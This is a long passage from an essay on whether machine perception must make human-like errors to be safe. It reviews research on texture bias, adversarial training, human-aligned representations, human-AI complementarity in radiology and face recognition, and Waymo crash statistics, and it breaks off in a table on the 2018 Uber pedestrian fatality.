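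In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. When they cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 percent, compared with 62 percent for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 76 percent for people. By this measure, the older network relied too much on local shapes, and better training removed much of this weakness without any human data.

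A stronger preference for shape does not help with every task. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied most on colour and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. They also cite Lucieri and others, who warn that pushing medical models towards shape may be counterproductive. A radiologist is unlikely to want a network to ignore tissue texture just because most people rely on outlines.

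Classifying by shape is a rule that people can put into words, and people learn such rules more easily than irregular ones. Someone might foresee, for example, that a shape-based system could mistake Robbins's hairless cat for a tiger. But the participants in these experiments classified pictures themselves and did not predict a network's answers. So the gain in predictability is still a guess, and it may be small on real roads, where shape and texture seldom conflict.

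### Training against the worst alteration

Adversarial training also starts with ordinary labelled photographs, but it alters each one during training in whatever way makes the network do worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and θ is the network's adjustable weights. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The alteration δ comes from a set S of permitted alterations. For ImageNet, researchers commonly permit any alteration that changes no pixel by more than 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. E is the average over photographs. The inner part is a search for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most for each photograph, and the outer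 part is a search for the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible.

A program approximates the worst alteration in a few steps. At each step, it nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any change that exceeds the limit. The network then learns from the altered photograph with the original label. Training this way takes several times as much computation, because each step adds another round, and Mądry and colleagues found that it also requires a considerably larger network.

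The method works against the kinds of attack it trains networks to resist. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust network in a later catalogue gets 75.3 percent right under a standard set of attacks.

### Patterns that people cannot see

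Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples are a consequence of ordinary training. Photographs contain faint patterns that indicate what is pictured, although people can't see or make sense of them. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor ears and tails over these patterns, so the network learns to use both. An attacker can then change the faint patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

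The argument depends on a definition. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted alteration:

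E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust.

Suppose that visible ears indicate the right class in 80 percent of photographs, and a faint pattern indicates it in 95 percent. If each feature takes only the values +1 and −1, the ears have a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the pattern 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An attacker can always reverse the pattern but can't change the ears. A network trained for accuracy will rely on the pattern, which makes it 95 percent accurate on unaltered photographs and always wrong under attack. A network that relies on the ears is 80 percent accurate in both cases.

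To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to people. They took a photograph of one thing, such as a dog, and altered it slightly, so that people still saw a dog but a standard network classified it as another, such as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures nevertheless did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of cats.

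They also ran the reverse experiment, using an adversarially trained network to make a version of the training set that kept mainly the features this network used. A second network, trained on this set in the ordinary way, withstood attacks fairly well even though its training included none.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making a network see as people do requires building human preferences, or priors, into its training. More photographs or a stricter test of accuracy won't be enough, because the faint patterns help with accuracy. Adversarial training includes one such prior, because whoever chooses the set S decides what size of change the network should ignore. They also warn that an explanation designed to look sensible to people may hide the patterns a network uses. This fits the case of the machine that was given only a grey picture but cited the green of the trees to explain its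 answer.

Others accept the experiment but doubt that the patterns are so alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features come from the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make them easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from a truly useful feature alone. Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples do not exploit such features. Still, the pictures with the wrong labels show that a network can learn something true about photographs that people can't see in them. An error that depends on such a pattern would be very hard to foresee by looking.

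### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In the example with the ears, robustness lowers accuracy by 15 points, and no training method could avoid this if those two features are the only ones available. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the general result to Tsipras and others, who showed that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict under certain distributions of data. Real photographs may not have such a distribution. People recognise most photographs correctly and hardly notice these alterations, so it must be possible to be both fairly accurate and fairly robust, at least on labels that people supplied. Researchers have also reduced the loss of accuracy by adding unlabelled photographs or by changing how training weighs ordinary accuracy against robustness.

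Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust networks still lose by comparing 186 of them with ordinarily trained networks. The 30 robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. The worst was 20.5 points behind and the best 0.4 points ahead. Across the four test settings, only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The gap had been narrowing, and the newest networks in the collection date from 2024.

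So the theory doesn't settle whether robust networks must be less accurate on real photographs, but in practice almost all of them have been. For a car, that loss of accuracy isn't justified if the only benefit is protection from attackers. Ordinary scenes far outnumber tampered signs, and 8.5 more errors per hundred ordinary pictures could do more harm than the attacks would. Adversarial training would be easier to justify if it also gave a network human-like categories.

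There is some evidence that training classifiers to be robust makes them see more as people do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that the larger alterations that fool robust classifiers can also change people's answers. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more stringently in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four robust classifiers and an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labeled differently. For example, one classifier called a picture a lion and another called it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each picture, with no time limit.

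People agreed with each classifier between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. These figures had to average 50 percent, because anyone who sided with one classifier rejected another. But a classifier that drew the boundaries between categories where people do could have matched them on more than 85 percent of its pictures, and none of the four came close. Each person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the pictures were not simply unreadable. The classifiers did no better than chance even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

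The researchers then tried 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones. All of the pictures came from a search for disagreement, so the figures would be higher on ordinary photographs. But adversarial training only controls what a network does very close to its training photographs, and nothing in the objective determines where the error boundary lies farther away.

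The participants labelled pictures but did not predict the classifiers' labels. Still, the figures show that someone who expected a classifier to give each picture the same label he did would have been right about half the time on the pictures aimed at that classifier, and about two thirds of the time on the rest.

### Human judgements as a training signal

People judge a lizard to be more like a dog than like a fern, but a label such as "lizard" doesn't contain that information. Researchers often collect judgements of likeness with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. People differ in their choices, so no model can match all of them. On the most widely used collection of these judgements, the highest possible score is about 67 percent, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022).

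Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, used these choices to improve representational alignment, meaning how closely a model's internal similarities between images match the similarities people judge. A network represents each picture as a long list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score s, and the scores for three pictures i, j and k give the probability that i and j belong together:

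P(i and j belong together) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

Human judgements are expensive, and the collection covered only 1,854 objects, with one picture of each. So the researchers first made a teacher model by taking a large existing vision model and learning a transformation of its lists of numbers, x′ = Wx + b, that brought its probabilities close to people's. Because the target was a set of probabilities instead of a single right answer, the teacher model also learned how much people disagreed.

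Next, they used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into broad clusters. They then had it judge as many sets of three photographs as they wanted, each with two from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A penalty for moving far from the original weights kept these models from losing what they had already learned.

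To test the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On sets of three very different kinds of thing, the original models matched the majority choice 36 to 57 percent of the time. After the extra training, they matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time, while an individual person matched the majority of the others 62 percent of the time. On sets within one category, such as three similar animals, most models started between 46 and 58 percent and rose to about 60 percent, still below the human figure of 66. Before the extra training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them close to other animals.

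The models also became better at ordinary tasks. With only one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, in one case to 2.7 times the original. The models performed better when the test photographs came from different subgroups than the training ones. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately, their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

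One result bears fairly directly on prediction. Before the extra training, a model's uncertainty on the broadest sets was only weakly correlated, if at all, with how long people took to answer (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were about 0.5. If a car's vision system were also unsure where people hesitate, a driver's hesitation would be a useful warning. But this result comes from judgements of likeness. The researchers did not ask people to predict a model's answers, and a model can still be confidently wrong about a picture that people find easy.

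In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Thomas Fel and others used information that the odd-one-out task doesn't record, which is the part of a picture a person relies on. People marked the regions that helped them recognise an object, and the training routine penalised a network when other regions drove its answer. They reported that networks had relied less on the regions people use as they became more accurate, and that the routine reversed this while also improving accuracy. If a network relies on the cat rather than the sofa to recognise a cat, a person might more easily guess when it will fail, such as when something hides the cat. But a person and a network can still interpret the same region differently.

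Both of these methods improved accuracy, so human signals don't have to make a machine worse. But in 8 of Muttenthaler and colleagues' 40 one-example tests, the extra training brought no improvement. The researchers also say that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect alignment may not always be desirable. Wolff and colleagues argue more generally that a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't, so its behaviour will usually differ from theirs. On this view, human signals help most while a network is worse than people at a task, and hinder it as it overtakes them.

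### Correcting the answers afterwards

All of these methods except blurring the test pictures require new training, which may be too expensive for a system already in use. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates leave the network alone and correct some of its answers, in three stages:

1. The network classifies the picture as usual and gives a probability for every class.
2. A second, much smaller model looks at these probabilities and judges whether the answer is probably wrong.
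3. If so, a third model judges what kind of error it is. If it looks human-like, the system keeps the answer. If it looks non-human, the system switches to the most probable class on the other side.

For pets, the two sides are cats and dogs. If the network's answer is "Persian" and both smaller models reject it, the system instead gives the dog breed that the network rated most likely. The smaller models are trained on the network's probabilities for its own training pictures, with the true labels showing where it was wrong. They never process the picture itself. The correction adds 0.1 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of the running time.

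On the medical images, the two sides are benign and malignant, so "non-human" there means dangerous, not necessarily strange. The paper reports these changes:

| Error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets: cats and dogs confused | 1,843 | 1,702 | −7.7% |
| Skin lesions: benign and malignant confused | 220 | 145 | −34.1% |
| – malignant lesions missed | 67 | 70 | +3 |
| – benign lesions called malignant | 153 | 75 | −78 |
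| Prostate tissue: benign and malignant confused | 191 | 167 | −12.6% |
| – malignant tissue missed | 136 | 115 | −21 |
| – benign tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 | −3 |

The largest improvement, on skin lesions, is the least reassuring because the correction halved the false alarms but led the system to miss three more cancers than before. A missed melanoma is usually much worse than the worry and unnecessary biopsies caused by false alarms. On prostate tissue, the overall improvement was smaller, but most of it came from missing fewer cancers, which is what a hospital would want.

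The second stage is weak. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.42 on skin lesions, 0.32 on pets and only 0.09 on prostate tissue. The system still fixed more errors than it introduced, because it intervened only when both of the smaller models flagged an error. A simpler method might work nearly as well. When the researchers trained the same kind of network only to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, it was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for the corrected system and 85.5 percent for the original.

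The paper describes the method as a way to bring errors closer to human expectations, but it reports no experiment with people. The results would probably seem more sensible to anyone who looked at them, because fewer cats are labelled as dogs, but the remaining errors may have become harder to predict. A doctor who has learned where the original network goes wrong now also has to learn when two further models will reverse its answer, and those models use a list of probabilities that she may never see.

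## When unlike errors make a person and a machine safer together

A machine whose errors are more human-like may be less useful as a check on people. If a radiologist and the machine both overlook a faint tumour, the machine hasn't helped that patient, however well the radiologist understands the machine. If the machine spots the tumour, she has a reason to look again, even if it misses other tumours that she would have seen. Researchers use the term complementarity for the gain from combining a person and a machine that make errors on different cases.

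Suppose a person and a machine each judge whether the same 100 X-rays show a fracture, and each gets 10 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so each disagreement exposes a mistake. When both are wrong they agree, and nobody has a reason to check.

| | One shared error | Eight shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, each exposing a mistake | 18 | 4 |
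| Shared mistakes that nobody notices | 1 | 8 |
| Errors left if someone settles every disagreement correctly | 1 | 8 |
| Errors left if someone settles 80% correctly | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Errors left if someone tosses a coin each time | 10 | 10 |
| Errors left if someone settles only 40% correctly | 11.8 | 10.4 |

The error consistency κ is 0 in the first column because chance alone would produce one shared error. In the second column, κ is about 0.78. A builder who raised κ that far without changing the machine's accuracy would leave seven more mistakes undetected.

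The last two rows show that unlike errors help only if whoever settles the disagreements is right more than half the time. Someone who usually settles them wrongly would be better off with a machine that shares his errors.

### When a pair beats its better member

The most that any pair can gain depends on two numbers. Let Ω be the share of cases on which the person is right and the machine wrong, and R the share on which the machine is right and the person wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, show that someone who always knew whom to believe would improve on the better of the two by

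largest gain = min(Ω, R)

In the example, the possible gain is 9 percentage points if the person and the machine share one error, and 2 points if they share eight. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the gain is at most 1 point, however different its errors are from the person's.

An actual person will correct only some of the machine's errors and will overturn some of its right answers. If he corrects a share c of the errors in Ω and overturns a share m of the right answers in R, the pair does better than the machine alone only if

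c × Ω > m × R

To do better than the person alone, the pair must also gain more from the machine's right answers than it loses when the person defers to the machine's wrong ones.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used a statistical program to resolve disagreements between people and neural networks. They asked 145 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks sorted the same 4,800 images. The program then combined a person's answer and confidence with a network's scores for all 16 categories.

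Their theory uses two quantities. A classifier's strength d is how far its score for the right label typically stands above its scores for the wrong ones, relative to random variation. The correlation ρ measures how far the scores of a person and a network vary together once the right answer is taken into account. The strength of the combined pair is

r = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ × d_H × d_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

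where H stands for the human and M for the machine. The pair with the higher r is the more accurate. If the program weighs the two in the best way, the pair beats its better member unless the weaker member's strength, as a fraction of the stronger's, exactly equals ρ, in which case the weaker member adds nothing. As long as that fraction is greater than ρ, a higher correlation makes the pair less accurate. For example, if one member is 80 percent as strong as the other, the pair is about 9 percent stronger than its better member at a correlation of 0.4, but only 1 percent stronger at 0.7.

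The correlation was about 0.4 between people and networks, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A less accurate partner can therefore be worth having if its errors are different enough.

Steyvers and colleagues also set a harder test, in which the mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Under their formula, with correlations close to those they measured, a network weaker than the person must be at least 79 percent as strong, and a person weaker than the network at least 72 percent as strong. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always do better than two people. Within these limits, a network less accurate than a person could still be more useful than a second person. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent as possible from human judgement, and remark that this conflicts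 with the aim of building models that imitate human vision.

The program relied heavily on confidence. When it had each member's confidence and a record of typical confusions, mixed pairs were right on 93.3 percent of the least noisy images and 74.8 percent of the noisiest. Without that information, they were right on 89.5 and 63.6 percent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) therefore lists two conditions for a team to gain: the members must make different errors, and each must tend to be more confident when right. A vision system that is fully confident when it misreads a scene fails the second condition.

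### Comparing faces

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues looked for such a gain in face recognition. Two networks judged whether each of 5,460 pairs of photographs showed the same person. At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs, and both were wrong on 137. People then judged all 363 pairs, plus 180 that both networks had got right. Three people judged each pair without seeing the networks' answers, and the researchers used the average of their answers as the human answer.

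The errors differed most when the photographs showed different people. The networks wrongly matched 126 of these pairs, but the human judges made the same mistake on only 6. The judges were much less reliable when the photographs showed the same person. They mistook about 30 percent of these pairs for different people, and their mistakes were concentrated on pairs the networks had also missed. A human reviewer would therefore protect people well against false matches, such as the one that led American police to wrongfully arrest Robert Williams in January 2020. The reviewer would be less help in finding missed matches.

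Without human review, the two networks together had an accuracy of 93.5 percent. If people reviewed a tenth of the pairs, starting with those on which the networks disagreed or were least certain, they would correct 148 pairs and raise accuracy by about 3 points. Reviewing as many pairs without this strategy would correct only 27. The reviewers would not have to foresee the errors, because they could use the networks' disagreement and uncertainty to choose which pairs to check.

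These figures come from combining answers that people and networks gave separately. Reviewers who saw the networks' answers might have judged differently. Both networks had also learned from the same collection of photographs, so other networks might disagree with people in cases where it helps less.

Human errors also depended on the participant's race. White participants were wrong on 10 percent of pairs of white faces and 45 percent of pairs of Black faces. Black participants were wrong on 4 percent of pairs of Black faces and 55 percent of pairs of white faces. The networks' error rate was between 7 and 9 percent for every group. Whether a machine makes different errors from its supervisor can therefore depend on who the supervisor is, although choosing reviewers by race would raise ethical problems.

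### Reading mammograms

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of people and AI working together. The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

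Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct result, so false alarms were no more common with AI. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group with cancers that screening had missed or that had appeared between screenings. That difference is small enough to be chance.

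In the trial, radiologists working with this software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. The trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the software and the radiologists making different errors. Software that made the same kinds of mistakes as radiologists, but fewer, might also have improved detection.

The trial also did not test whether radiologists could predict the software's errors. Some may have learned its tendencies, which may have helped them. But screening improved without the hospitals first having to show that radiologists could predict its mistakes. This is evidence against the claim that machine perception must be predictable to be safe, at least where a trained person can study the image and reject the machine's suggestion. It is much weaker evidence about cars, because drivers have less time.

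### Cues that people cannot see

Software that uses parts of an image that a radiologist ignores may find a tumour that she misses. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues cite work by Taro Makino and others, who found that breast cancer screening networks used features that radiologists often ignore, outside the areas that radiologists found suspicious.

Other machines use signals that people can't sense. Radar can detect a stopped lorry in fog, and lidar can measure the distance to a wall in the dark. A car required to make the same mistakes as a human driver would have to ignore these signals and might hit the lorry. But the driver can't check these signals by looking. If the car brakes in thick fog, he can't tell whether the radar has detected a lorry or a false echo, so he has to rely on whoever tested the radar.

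Medical images also contain information that doctors can't see. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that networks could identify patients' race from mammograms, CT scans, and X-rays of the chest, limbs and neck. They still did well on images from other collections. Race could also be read from a network trained only to recognise returning patients, with scores of 0.83 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

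The same ability could be dangerous in a network that makes diagnoses. Suppose doctors at some hospitals had ordered fewer tests for Black patients and so recorded fewer of their illnesses. A network trained on those records could learn to report fewer illnesses in Black patients, using a pattern in the X-ray that no radiologist can see. A radiologist might still notice an illness the network had missed, but she couldn't tell from the image why the network had missed it or which patients were most at risk. A hospital could find the problem by comparing the network's error rates between groups of patients, as long as it had reliable diagnoses to check the network's reports against.

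An invisible cue can therefore reveal a real tumour or act as a shortcut, like the metal token on the pneumonia scans. The person checking the machine's answer often can't tell which kind of cue it used.

### Which advice people believe

Someone who can't see what the machine has found may dismiss it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a study of another Swedish trial, led by Karin Dembrower. Software and two radiologists examined the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. Radiologists then discussed the mammograms that any of the three had flagged and decided which women to call back for more tests. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

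| Who flagged the mammogram | Women called back | Had cancer, of those called back | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

When one radiologist flagged a mammogram, the AI's agreement was a much stronger sign of cancer than the other radiologist's. This may be because the same harmless shadows tend to mislead radiologists, though the AI may also have been more accurate. Yet the radiologists called back fewer women when the AI agreed with one of them than when they agreed with each other.

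They also dismissed more than 95 percent of the flags that came from the AI alone. This doesn't prove that they trusted the software too little, because they may have picked out the most convincing flags. The researchers also point out that the signs in these images may have been less obvious to a radiologist. At the time, nobody had counted how many of the women whose flags were dismissed turned out to have cancer.

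Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether people prefer advice from a machine that makes errors like their own. In the main experiment, 596 people judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. They gave an answer, saw a machine's advice and could then change their answer. For the first 25 questions they also learned whether they and the machine had been right, and for the next 25 they earned money for correct answers.

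The researchers made up the machines' answers, which let them compare equally accurate machines with different errors. The human-like machine was wrong on the questions most people found hard. A second was wrong only on questions most people got right, and a third made errors at random.

| | Human-like errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
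| Person then switched to the machine's answer | 43% | 26% |
| Switched when the advice was right (estimate) | 47% | 36% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong (estimate) | 34% | 12% |

People were more willing to believe the human-like machine, but its advice seldom differed from what they already thought. The opposite machine changed more answers overall and improved people's accuracy slightly more, a difference that was only just statistically significant. It also fell further short of its potential, because people rejected much of its good advice on hard questions.

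The last two rows come from the paper's statistical model. They suggest that people were better at telling good advice from bad when the machine's errors were unlike their own, though Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. One likely reason is that the opposite machine made its mistakes on easy questions, where people could see that it was wrong.

Participants rated the human-like machine about 0.6 points more predictable on a five-point scale. They also rated it more accurate, though it was not. Nobody asked them to predict its answers, so the rating shows only that human-like errors make a machine *feel* predictable. Real machines are also unlikely to be as similar to people, or as different from them, as these were.

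### Seeing the machine's answer first

Participants in that experiment had to answer before they saw the advice. If people see the machine's answer first, they may adopt its errors. Shi and colleagues found signs of this in 3,957 text questions about facts, bias, unsafe plans and deceptive AI systems. Groups of three people without AI help were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and an AI model called Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent on its own. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0 percent.

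When people first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose on the questions that Sonnet got right, where it needed no correction. The researchers did not design this comparison to establish cause and effect, but it suggests that help from a machine can make people's errors more like the machine's.

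Computer programs also had trouble choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two alone. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, choosing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 percent for the AI alone to 69.3 percent. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. Steyvers and colleagues' program may have worked better because the networks' scores were more informative and people and networks were closer in accuracy.

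People who overrule a machine often do so when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent. More detailed advice and explanations made them follow the AI more often, but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments of this kind, 106 of them according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them was more likely to help when people were better than the AI at the task.

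When a person and a machine make the same error, their agreement also makes the person surer of the wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They failed to adopt correct advice 3.9 percent of the time overall, but 64.5 percent of the time when one AI had agreed with their wrong answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a related mistake, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence even when it rests on what they already know. If the same glare hides a pedestrian from both a driver and a camera, their agreement is not independent evidence that the road is empty.

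Hospitals can keep human judgement independent by choosing when people see the machine's answer. In the screening procedure described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, two radiologists finish their usual readings before the AI's results are used, so the software can't influence them. An additional reader then examines the cases that the AI flagged and the radiologists did not.

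Comparing his judgment with the car's takes time that a driver doesn't have, and he doesn't record his view of every scene for the car to check against its own. He may see a parked fire engine that the car has missed and brake if he is looking at the road, but if he is looking at his phone, he can't catch the car's error, however unlike their errors would have been. A computer can compare a camera with radar many times a second without waiting for him, so engineers can get some of the benefit of unlike errors by pairing sensors that fail in different conditions.

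## Driverless cars: fewer crashes, and mistakes drivers would not make

Driverless taxis are the largest real-world test of whether a machine has to make human-like mistakes to be safe around people. Nobody sits at the wheel to catch their errors, and pedestrians and other drivers never see what the cars have detected. Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, which suggests that strange errors are not enough to make a machine dangerous. Yet in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of mistakes that had injured nobody.

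### Counting the crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which would be about 203 over the same distance.

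Crash rates are hard to compare fairly because companies and drivers don't report the same things. During the study period, companies had to tell the regulator about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors, which even a light bump can break.

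They began with 1,692 records from all companies and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or the event did not amount to a crash. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of those 159.

The result depends heavily on this judgement. Driverless Waymos had 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. But Waymo would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, or 45 percent. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16 percent of the incidents the researchers judged too minor, so an error large enough to reverse the result is unlikely.

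Waymo's crash rate was more than 70 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent above the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48 percent below.

The human drivers also used a different mix of roads. About half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. A fifth of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. The mileage figures don't show how far anyone drove on each kind of road, so the researchers couldn't correct for this. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

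Waymo's own comparison covers more driving. It runs to the end of June 2026 and adds Atlanta to the four cities. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and in 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

| | IIHS study | Waymo's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
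| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| People's injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The rates differ because the two comparisons calculate them differently. Waymo includes every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, while the IIHS study usually leaves out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then walked away. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 in the IIHS study, which covers the surrounding region, and 6.71 in Waymo's figures, about five times as high. The overall reductions nearly match, which is reassuring, but both rely on the same crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplied.

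The argument for human-like errors is strongest for pedestrians, so their crash figures are an especially good test of it. By Waymo's count, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Pedestrians have been much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, whatever the cars fail to see.

### What the averages leave out

Deaths are too rare for us to learn much about them from the IIHS study. The driverless Waymos in the study had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Even at the human rate, there was about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Waymo's larger figures are more informative because they combine deaths with serious injuries. They include about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

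Both comparisons also leave out freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study, and Waymo compares its cars with people on surface streets only. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the cars would do elsewhere, but the reduction in crashes still holds where they drive.

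Nobody can extend the result to other companies either. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes worth reporting that involved cars from Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, but they could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

Teoh and colleagues add that a driverless car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a car could beat that average and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would not.

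### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Movement the software expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
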